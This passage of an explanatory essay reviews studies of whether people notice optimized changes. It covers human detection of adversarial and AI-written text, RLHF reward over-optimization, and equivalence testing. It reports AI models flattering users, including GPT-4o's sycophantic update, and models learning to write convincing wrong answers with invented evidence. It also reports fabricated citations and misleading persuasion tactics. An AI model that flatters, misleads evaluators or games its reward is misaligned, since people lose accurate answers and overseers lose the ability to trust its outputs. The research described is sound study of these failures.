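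The researchers then reset TextFooler's limits to match people's answers. They raised the minimum similarity between swapped words from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for whole passages at 0.98, and rejected any change that made a grammar checker report a new error.

| Reviews | Meaning rating, before | Meaning rating, after | Attack success, before | Attack success, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films (IMDB) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
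| Businesses (Yelp) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Single sentences about films | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |

Most of TextFooler's successes had therefore depended on the loose limits. Removing the word limit had the largest effect, bringing the success rate on single sentences back up to 52.9%. The rate was 28.7% without the passage limit and 11.6% without the grammar checker. The stricter attack was also harder to notice, though people could still tell real sentences from altered ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%.

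### Nine attacks and 378 readers

In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) ran a larger test with nine word-substitution attacks, including TextFooler. 378 adults each read five altered and five unaltered reviews of up to 50 words. They read the reviews one at a time, without seeing the original versions of the altered ones.

The readers judged 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the unaltered ones to be computer-altered. This gives a d′ of about 1.05, almost the same as in the 2020 study, although most of the attacks were different. For the least suspicious attack, they judged 47% of the reviews to be computer-altered. The researchers deliberately included lightly and heavily altered reviews in similar numbers, so the rate could be higher or lower for texts an attacker would typically produce.

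Many of the changes also affected the meaning. Readers correctly identified 89% of the unaltered reviews as positive or negative, but only 72% of the altered ones. For two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, the figure was 55%, little better than guessing. If a substitution turns a positive review into a negative one, the classifier's new label is correct, but the attack still counts as a success.

Readers were much more likely to suspect altered reviews that they found unclear. They suspected 87% of those they rated least clear but only 26% of those they rated clearest, which is close to the rate for unaltered reviews.

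The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues used found errors in 17.7% of the altered reviews, whereas people who saw both versions reported new errors in 40.6%. The stricter version of TextFooler introduced no errors according to the checker, but its changes had to pass that same checker during the search, so readers might well have found some.

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggests that grammatical errors made readers more suspicious. One question was whether a text respected grammar rules. Readers suspected 73% of the texts for which the recorded answer was "no" and 45% of those for which it was "yes". Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that errors did not raise suspicion, but they may have misread the answers.

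Later findings are mixed. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) relied on human judges because automatic similarity measures had agreed poorly with people's judgments in an earlier study. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which altered scientific papers to mislead AI reviewers, found synonym changes hard to spot even for readers who knew to look for them. A paper is far longer than a short review, so a few odd words may be easier to miss.

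### Five readers who use AI to write

An article written entirely by AI usually has no original to compare it with, so the proxy for human perception is a detector, a program that estimates whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Someone can revise the article until the detector rates it as human-written, but readers may still recognize it as AI-written.

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, tested this with 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and AI models wrote the other half using the same titles and subtitles. Readers saw one article at a time, labelled it as human-written or AI-generated, and explained their choice. They were not told whether they were right.

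Four of the readers rarely or never used AI for writing. In the first set of 60 articles, they flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. Their confidence still averaged 4.03 out of 5.

The other five readers often used AI for writing or editing, and they judged all 300 articles. These included 30 AI-written articles that AI had then paraphrased and 30 "humanized" ones, which the researchers had tried to make these same readers mistake for human writing.

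| Reader | All AI articles detected | Humanized articles detected | Human articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.7% | 90.0% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 86.7% | 12.0% |
| 3 | 59.3% | 0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 97.3% | 100% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% |
| Majority vote | 99.3% | 100% | 0% |

The readers' majority vote was wrong about one of the 300 articles, and paraphrasing made almost no difference to their accuracy. Some software did far worse. Binoculars, an open-source detector, missed 28 of the 30 humanized articles. Pangram, a commercial detector, did about as well as the majority vote.

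The vote worked so well partly because the readers made different mistakes. Individual experts detected 87% of the AI articles on average. If five readers are each right 87% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. These readers looked for different things. One noticed names that AI models tend to give invented people, another focused on how an article flowed, and a third checked whether the quotations sounded natural.

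Word choice was the most common cue, appearing in 53% of the experts' explanations. They also mentioned formulaic sentences (36%), grammar and punctuation (25%), a lack of originality (24%) and quotations that all sounded alike (22%). The inexperienced readers often looked for the wrong signs. They took any unusual word or neutral tone as evidence of AI, and they expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than AI, though people made more.

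A reader's skill at detecting AI text may not carry over to newer models. Reader 3 detected 87% to 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by a newer model, o1-pro, even before humanizing. The o1-pro articles used more contractions and slang, which Reader 3 took as signs of a human writer. An engineer who relied on this reader alone would have concluded that the humanized articles were undetectable.

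### Do expert readers still succeed?

Other studies also found that most people are poor at this task. In Loth, Kappes and Pahl's *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 people could not reliably tell AI news articles from human ones, though those who reported more expertise did better. In *TURING* (2026), 214 participants judged 500 texts in ten genres and were correct about 59% of the time. Two detection programs reached 88% in the same study.

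Professional knowledge of a subject doesn't seem to be enough to tell AI text from human writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, includes a study in which university lecturers recognized 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. By contrast, the 19 readers in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), a study of the upper limit of human accuracy, averaged 87.6% across nine languages.

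In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers compared pairs of texts, and those who were told immediately whether they were right got better at detecting AI-generated text. Without this feedback, people made the most errors when they felt most confident, so measured accuracy is a better basis than confidence for choosing a panel of experts.

No one seems to have published a repeat of Russell's experiment with the models of late 2026, so we don't know whether frequent users would still do as well. Current AI text still contains signs that software can recognize. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, asked general-purpose AI models to judge more than 36,000 documents. One model, Gemini 4 Carbon, detected 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human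 ones. The models' explanations matched traits of AI writing that earlier researchers had described, so an attentive person might be able to see some of the same signs.

But according to *StoryScope* (2026), a study of AI fiction, the surface habits of AI style are fading, while models' choices about plot and storytelling still differ from those of human authors. Readers who rely mainly on vocabulary, the most common cue in Russell's study, could misjudge text from newer models, much as Reader 3 did with o1-pro.

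Some AI text also gets past detectors without becoming worse to read. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) compared trained writers' imitations of well-known authors with AI imitations. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the excerpts from ordinary AI models as AI-written, but 3% of those from models trained further on each author's books. With this further training, the estimated chance that readers with graduate training in creative writing would choose the AI excerpt for its quality rose from about 27% to 58%. For general readers, it rose from 57% to 70%.

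The altered reviews scored well with the software but readers disliked them, whereas this training improved the ratings from both. However, the study measured preference, so readers may still have been able to tell which excerpts were AI-written. The difference between liking a text and noticing how it was made also matters for answers from AI models trained on approval.

Readers in the detection studies knew they were looking for AI text, but people reading their own messages usually aren't looking for it. *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, written by researchers for Katie Couric Media, describes a 2026 study in which people judged the sender of a personal message, such as an apology. Those who knew AI had written the message thought the sender lazy or insincere, but those who had heard nothing about its origin judged the sender as favourably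 as people who believed a person had written it.

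## What do people notice in AI answers trained to win human approval?

Readers can like a text without knowing what wrote it, and AI companies use people's preferences to train their assistants. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. The company then trains the assistant to give answers that score highly on that model.

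People sometimes notice a change within days, as ChatGPT's users did when an April 2025 update made it start flattering them. But in a 2024 experiment, people approved more wrong answers from AI after it was trained to win human approval than before.

### How ratings become a training goal

A reward model gives each answer a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula described earlier turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

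P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the raters' recorded choices are as probable as possible. The company then trains the assistant to maximize

average r − λ × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the assistant has moved from the starting model. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, averaged over the trained assistant's answers. The penalty discourages answers that the starting model would rarely have given, because the reward model has seen few answers like them.

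The best trade-off multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a frank answer or a flattering one, and raters prefer the flattering one 55% of the time. An accurate reward model scores the flattering answer 0.2 higher. With λ = 0.05, this slight preference multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.2/0.05), which is about 55, so the trained assistant flatters 98% of the time.

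### Approval involves more than unnoticed faults

Raters mark an answer down for a fault they notice, but they may also mark it down for an unwelcome truth, or mark it up for a confident tone. One can divide the score into three parts:

r = q + b + e

Here q is how good the answer would seem to people with enough time and knowledge to check it, b is how much haste and bias add to ordinary ratings, and e is the reward model's error in predicting those ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes true correctness, human ratings and the reward used in training.

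Training can raise the score through any of these parts. If it raises e, people will dislike the answers when they see them. Wen and colleagues cite a 2017 summarizer whose barely readable summaries scored high on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with reference summaries. If training raises b, people will approve of answers they would reject after a proper check.

### When the score rises and the answers get worse

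In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a developer optimizes too hard against a reward model. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy models. They then optimized answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

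They used reinforcement learning, which changes the assistant itself, and best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant writes n answers and the proxy picks one. Either way, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

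α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly over-optimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β), and the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers gives the largest possible gain, 1, while picking the best of about 22,000 gives only 0.75. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

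Larger reward models and more comparisons improved gold scores. A KL penalty worked no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

The gold score probably fell because the proxy was systematically wrong about the unusual answers that optimization favoured. If the proxy's error had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have risen more slowly than the proxy's score but would never have dropped.

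In this experiment, the gold model both labelled the training data and judged the results, so b was zero by design. The experiment measured the effect of e and could not have revealed a weakness that raters and judges share.

### What later work changed

Some newer methods train the assistant directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this did not remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the better measure and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods.

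Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. It grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the attainable gain by only about 41%. Allowing K to grow much beyond log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimization. The formula fit experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well, but a 70-billion-parameter model again took the place of people. More data of this kind reduces e. It would not reduce b, because a million hasty ratings contain the same bias as a thousand.

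An experiment at Google DeepMind came closer to testing b. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model judging its solutions. As training went on, the judge approved more solutions, but fewer were correct. The reward came directly from the judge's verdicts, so the model had learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, rather than to exploit a poor prediction of those verdicts.

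In another version, a critic argued against each solution before the judge decided. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed high through much more training. Training on the known correct answers gave 77.3% accuracy. The judge was an AI, and people may not be misled by the same solutions.

### The update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Users complained that it flattered them, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model also gave slogans celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

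OpenAI published two explanations of GPT‑4o's sycophancy. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes it to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is more detailed and describes an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish tests that separated the effects of the changes.

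Most of the checks before release looked good:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on prepared questions | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI trusted the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. It has since said that it will treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good, and will add tests for sycophancy.

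The user test and the later complaints do not necessarily contradict each other. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so if only one in 10,000 had complained, that would have been 50,000 people. The test recorded averages, such as the share of thumbs-up ratings. Those averages could rise even if a minority found the flattery obvious and unpleasant, or if people liked each compliment but grew tired of hearing them all the time.

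Two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) suggest that many users would not have objected. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a conflict and read an AI reply that either supported their behaviour or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic assistant.

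People who got the sycophantic version rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. They also became less willing to repair the relationship. Their certainty that they were right rose by about two points on a seven-point scale in the imagined conflicts and one point in the real ones.

Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the supportive reply with a franker one. The ratings also can't show whether people missed the flattery or noticed and enjoyed it. Either way, a reward model trained on such ratings would learn to favour flattery.

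### Length, formatting and citations

Raters can see at a glance that an answer is long, has neat headings or cites many sources, but checking its content takes work. An answer can therefore win a comparison because of these features when its content alone would not have won. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which researchers trained a model on a reward learned from upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, and the model's answers became longer and worse.

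AI judges can also favour long arguments. In early trials by Kenton and colleagues, this led the critic to write much longer arguments, and the critic began to win on almost every problem. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from fully explaining complicated errors.

People who rank AI models by users' votes can correct for length by adding it to the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose two models are equally good, but one writes answers twice as long, and users' preference for longer answers adds 0.3 to its score. That model will win about 57% of the votes. If the rankers estimate this bonus from many pairs of models and subtract it, the two models come out equal. The same method can correct for the number of headings, bold phrases or bullet points. It has a drawback similar to that of VMAF NEG, the video score that gives no credit for enhancement, since it may also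 remove credit for extra length that readers found useful.

Correcting the reward during training is harder. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* tested a length penalty and found that it did not reduce over-optimization and might have made it worse.

Citations can hide a more serious fault, because readers can't tell from a reference alone whether the source exists. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) used 900 questions about law, science and medicine to compare models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. Fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. The trained models also invented far more citations when the question asked for sources.

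Naboulsi then built a simple preference model that used only surface features of the citations, which don't show whether the sources exist. It preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they included more citations. But this does not prove that rewards caused the fabrication. Models that had only learned to follow instructions might also produce references on request, whether or not the references were real.

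### Wrong answers that became harder to reject

Wen and colleagues tested whether training for approval makes errors harder for people to catch, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was right, and they could consult the passage. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run their own tests.

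For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model with a general reward model, based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare AI answers. They trained another with a specific reward model, based on people's judgments of arguments in the same task. For the programming task, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because students in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own.

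| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong judgments, before | Wrong judgments, after | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy hardly changed. With the specific reward model, readers ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

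Readers approved more of the wrong answers but apparently slightly fewer of the right ones, so they had not simply become more lenient. With the general reward model, about half of the answers were wrong, and the share of wrong answers that readers approved rose by 23.5 points. That increase alone should have raised overall approval by almost 12 points, but overall approval rose by only 9.4. The comparison is inexact because the figures come from somewhat different sets of questions.

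Before training, faults often showed in the writing. One argument started by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and used more convincing invented evidence. Faulty programs became harder to read and passed the tests that students wrote to check them. In one example, a student noticed that the untrained model's program was faulty, though it passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the faults in the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8%.

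Lack of effort doesn't explain the result either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When the researchers rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often when they were wrong.

### Was the training realistic?

The main objection is that the models in the reading task had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts), Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll report that the experiment's code cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never received the passages, so they could score arguments only on how plausible they sounded.

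The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also used a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they went back to shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

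The original researchers told them that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators often lack time to check a long source. That fairly describes many reviewers, but it doesn't explain why the assistant itself should lack the passage.

This objection weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces such answers, but it does not undo the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The critics did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three models. A smaller flaw is that the code in the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Together, the two experiments suggest that a model learns to be right if it has the means and the reward depends on it, and otherwise learns to be convincing.

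No one seems to have repeated the human part of the study with a current model, though two papers from October 2026 address related questions. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) measured how far 835 people's opinions moved after they read political texts. Training a model on persuasive examples increased the effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added only 0.03, so preference training does not always make a model more convincing. But the model was small, and the study measured changes of opinion, not whether readers caught errors.

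*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded a model only for persuading another program to convict or acquit in cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court. No people judged the arguments. The model began to use more false information and misrepresentation, especially when the other program was hard to persuade.

### Why people noticed the flattery but missed the errors

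GPT-4o's flattery came at least partly from exploiting people's bias toward agreement. The model's additional reward came from real users' ratings, and real users also liked the update in the A/B test. It therefore doesn't fit well with the possible explanation that GPT-4o's training exploited a mistake in a reward model, while Wen's exploited weaknesses in people. A reward model mistake would fit a case like the unreadable summaries.

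Whether people notice a fault seems to depend more on where it lies. Users see praise as they read an answer, and they can compare it with what they know about their own work. A student who rushed an essay has good reason to doubt an assistant that calls it brilliant. An invented quotation from a long passage looks real until someone searches for it, and a reader with three minutes may not have time to do that.

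The number of answers people see also matters. Suppose a frank assistant would call 20% of a user's ideas excellent and a flattering one would call 80% excellent. The flattering assistant is only four times as likely to call a single idea excellent, and that idea may really be good, but it is 1,024 times as likely to call five in a row excellent. Raters who judge one answer at a time never see this pattern, but regular users do, and after a release they can also compare answers with one another.

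Seeing more answers helps much less when the faults are hidden. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong and a reviewer fully checks five at random, the chance of finding at least one error is about 42%. Any wrong answers among the other 95 may look fine to the reviewer.

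## How can a claim that people will not notice be tested?

An engineer who claims that people won't notice a change has to say which people, under what conditions, and how often they might still notice it. An experiment can then refute a claim such as "at most 1% of phone users who see one picture at a time will report a fault" or "trained viewers who can switch between a picture and its original will pick the altered one less than 55% of the time." Evidence for the first claim does little to support the second, because people miss more when they have no original for comparison.

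Before seeing any results, the engineer should decide exactly what claim to test, how many people to test it on and what counts as success. Otherwise it is easy to run several tests and report the most flattering one. For example, people who listened to Qin's attacks on speech recognizers seemed to notice almost nothing or quite a lot, depending on which of three questions they answered.

### Testing what the optimizer finally produces

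The test samples should come from the finished system. Developers often have human ratings of ordinary distortions or of an earlier version's output, but those samples contain few of the faults that the final optimizer will find. Once the proxy and the optimizer are final, the engineer should run them on originals that nobody used during development, including difficult cases such as clear skies, flat logos and recordings with silences. Repeating the search from several starting points also helps, because different runs can find different loopholes. If the engineer then repairs the proxy, the optimizer will produce different outputs, which need a new test.

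People should see or hear these samples mixed with unaltered items, to measure how often they report faults that aren't there. The test should also include the originals, because synthesized pictures can look like each other and still differ obviously from the original photograph.

Careless answers are a bigger problem here than in most experiments because they make a change look less noticeable. Suppose attentive viewers rate altered pictures 0.25 points below real ones. If a quarter of all answers are random, the gap shrinks to about 0.19, and the pictures could wrongly pass a test that allows a gap of up to 0.2.

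Fazlija and colleagues hid six checks in their survey of altered photographs. Three were badly damaged pictures that no attentive viewer should call real, and three contained written instructions to choose a particular answer. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more. After all exclusions and some dropouts, 346 of the 599 people they had invited remained. The researchers also recommend excluding viewers who average 2.5 seconds or less per picture, or who give the same answer 11 or more times in a row.

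### Reporting the worst items

A good average can hide a few bad items. Suppose viewers give real photographs an average of 0.9 on a scale from −2 to +2. They rate 95% of the altered pictures just as highly, but give the other 5% the lowest score, −2. The two averages differ by 0.05 × 2.9, or about 0.15, although one altered picture in 20 is an obvious fake.

Such a result may be good enough for a claim about typical pictures, but a claim about every picture must hold for the hardest one. Wallis and colleagues argue that a model of vision that discards only what the eye discards should produce metamers for any photograph, so it should be judged by the photograph with the lowest critical scale. They estimated critical scales of about 0.14 for their two hardest pictures, well below the average of 0.22 for scene-like pictures, and even those estimates are probably too high.

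Some items will score badly by chance. Suppose 20 people try to pick the altered version of each of 100 pictures, and nobody can see any difference. About two of the pictures will get 15 or more correct answers. The engineer should therefore show the worst items to new people before concluding that they have visible faults.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

Researchers often test whether people's answers differ significantly between altered and unaltered items, and take a non-significant result as proof that people can't tell them apart. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) illustrates the mistake with a medical trial of two treatments for bleeding. A calculation had suggested that the trial needed 1,800 patients, but it had only 100. This gave it a 5% chance of finding a significant difference, even if one treatment was better by a worthwhile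 amount. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, but their data were compatible with cure rates up to 20 percentage points apart.

A small or careless study is more likely to find no significant difference, so treating that result as evidence that people will not notice a change favours weak tests. This mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and nearly all of them relied on a non-significant result.

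No statistical test can confirm that two averages are exactly equal, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out. An equivalence test can show that they differ by less than a margin fixed in advance. The usual method is called two one-sided tests, or TOST. Let Δ be the true average rating of unaltered items minus that of altered items, and let the margin be 0.2 points. The researcher tries to reject two hypotheses:

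H₁: Δ ≤ −0.2 (altered items score at least 0.2 higher)

H₂: Δ ≥ 0.2 (altered items score at least 0.2 lower)

If the data reject both, the researcher can conclude that the difference is smaller than 0.2 in either direction. For a measured difference D with standard error SE, the test statistics are:

t₁ = (D + 0.2)/SE

t₂ = (D − 0.2)/SE

With about 50 people and the usual 5% error rate, t₁ has to be above 1.68 and t₂ below −1.68. If a study finds D = 0.07 with a standard error of 0.06, then t₁ = 0.27/0.06 = 4.5 and t₂ = −0.13/0.06 = −2.17, so the study shows equivalence. A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% confidence interval, D ± 1.68 × SE, lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

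The table compares this study, A, with three other invented ones.

| Study | D | SE | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | 0.06 | −0.03 to 0.17 | No | Yes |
| B | 0.07 | 0.12 | −0.13 to 0.27 | No | Not shown |
| C | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.22 to 0.38 | Yes | No |

Study B found the same difference as study A, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a difference of 0.2. Study C found a real difference that is small enough to disregard, if 0.2 was a sensible margin.

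Narrower margins require more people. According to Lakens, if two separate groups rate the items and there is no true difference, a margin of 0.5 standard deviations requires about 70 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations requires 429 per group, and 0.1 requires 1,713. Studies in which the same people rate both kinds of item usually need fewer.

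The margin is also the easiest part to dispute. Fazlija and colleagues based theirs on random variation between groups of raters, not on what viewers care about. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a better basis from medicine. When patients with back pain mark their pain on a 100 mm line, they say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal" once the mark has changed by 9 mm. An engineer could similarly look for the rating gap at which users start to complain.

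If there is no such basis for the margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest difference that the researchers have the resources to detect. This is risky when a company tests its own product, because recruiting fewer people would give it a wider margin. With 100 people per group, the margin would be about 0.41 standard deviations.

### Faults that people rarely notice

A claim that people will almost never notice a fault is about a rate, so an equivalence test, which compares averages, is the wrong test for it. If people notice a fault in 1% of exposures, there is about a 60% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that nobody will notice it in 50 independent trials. Over 100,000 exposures, people would notice it about 1,000 times.

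If nobody notices a change in n independent trials, the test still sets an upper limit on the detection rate. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of no detections, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small rates, this is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a detection | Upper bound on the rate | Detections at that rate in 100,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5,800 |
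| 300 | 1.0% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

These bounds assume that the trials are independent, but repeated answers from the same person usually aren't. Suppose 1% of people would notice the fault every time and everyone else would always miss it. If five people answered ten times each, the test would have 50 answers but would miss the fault 95% of the time. Similarly, showing one picture to 3,000 people reveals little about other pictures.

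Forced choice is a poor way to look for rare faults. If people notice a fault in 1% of trials and guess between two options in the rest, they will be right 50.5% of the time. An experiment would need about 62,000 answers for an 80% chance of distinguishing that from guessing every time. Asking people to report anything that looks wrong takes far fewer trials, as long as they seldom report faults in unaltered items.

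### Choosing a kind of test

The more sensitive a test is, the less it usually resembles ordinary use.

| Test | What people do | Sensitivity to small changes | Resemblance to ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated rating | Grade one item without the original | Low | High |
| MUSHRA | Score several versions beside the original | Moderate | Low |
| ABX | Say whether X matches A or B | High if they can switch and replay | Low |
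| Flicker | Pick the picture that alternates with its original | Very high | Very low |
| JPEG's boosted comparison | Compare versions with exaggerated faults | Very high | Very low |

In an ABX test, A and B are the original and the altered version, and X is a copy of one of them. Scores can be close to chance even when listeners can hear the change. If a listener who doesn't know which of A and B is the original has to judge both which one is altered and whether X is, they answer correctly when both judgments are right or both are wrong. In a standard detection model, a change of one just-noticeable difference (JND) gives about 59% correct in ABX, compared with 75% in ordinary forced choice. The fifteen researchers who listened to Schwarzer's attacks on speech denoisers scored 59% in a test of this kind. If they did not know which clip was the original, their score is compatible with a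 change of about one JND, but also with a change that nobody could hear.

MUSHRA is better for measuring how much people mind a difference than for showing that they can't hear one. The hidden copy of the original is a useful check, because a listener who marks it down has failed to recognize it. But a version that scores 95 out of 100 may still be easy to tell from the original. The scores can also depend on the other versions in the set, since a slight fault seems smaller beside a badly muffled recording.

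The JPEG committee's newer method for measuring fine quality differences goes further than the flicker test. Software enlarges the pictures, exaggerates their errors and makes them flicker, and viewers choose between the results. Viewers also compare the pictures without these changes, and a statistical model uses both sets of answers to estimate how many just-noticeable differences (JNDs) separate the pictures under normal viewing. The method can distinguish pictures that would all be rated "excellent" in an ordinary test. However, it was developed for compression, so its estimates may be less accurate for the unusual faults that other optimizers produce.

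The choice of images to compare can matter more than the test format. Wallis and colleagues repeated part of their odd-one-out experiment as an ABX test, and observers were again poor at telling two synthesized pictures apart. Including the original photographs affected the results much more than changing the format did.

A sensible first step is a sensitive test. If trained people can't find the change with the original beside it, ordinary users are unlikely to find it without the original. If the trained people do find it, a more realistic test can show how many users notice it and whether they mind.

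### Using an optimizer to expose a metric's faults

Optimization can also help find the samples to show people. In maximum differentiation competition, a computer creates pictures on which two models disagree as much as possible. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) introduces the method with a bright square on a darker background. One model predicts the square's contrast from the difference in luminance between the square and the background, and the other divides that difference by the background's luminance.

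Suppose the background has a luminance of 20 and the square 40, on a screen that can show values from 10 to 100. The computer changes both values to raise or lower one model's prediction as far as possible while keeping the other's the same.

| Prediction held constant | Background and square | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | 10 and 30 | 20 | 2 |
| Difference | 80 and 100 | 20 | 0.25 |
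| Ratio | 10 and 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Ratio | 50 and 100 | 50 | 1 |

People then say which picture in each pair has more contrast. If they nearly always choose the picture with 10 and 30 over the one with 80 and 100, the difference model is wrong, because it predicts the same contrast for both. If they can't decide between the other two pictures, this test has not ruled out the ratio model.

For photographs, the program starts from a noisy copy and changes it step by step. Let g₁ be the direction in which the first metric rises fastest, and g₂ the same for the second. To change the second metric without changing the first, the program moves along

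g₂ − (g₂·g₁ / g₁·g₁) g₁

which is g₂ without the part that would affect the first metric. After each step, it makes a small correction to bring the first metric back to its starting value.

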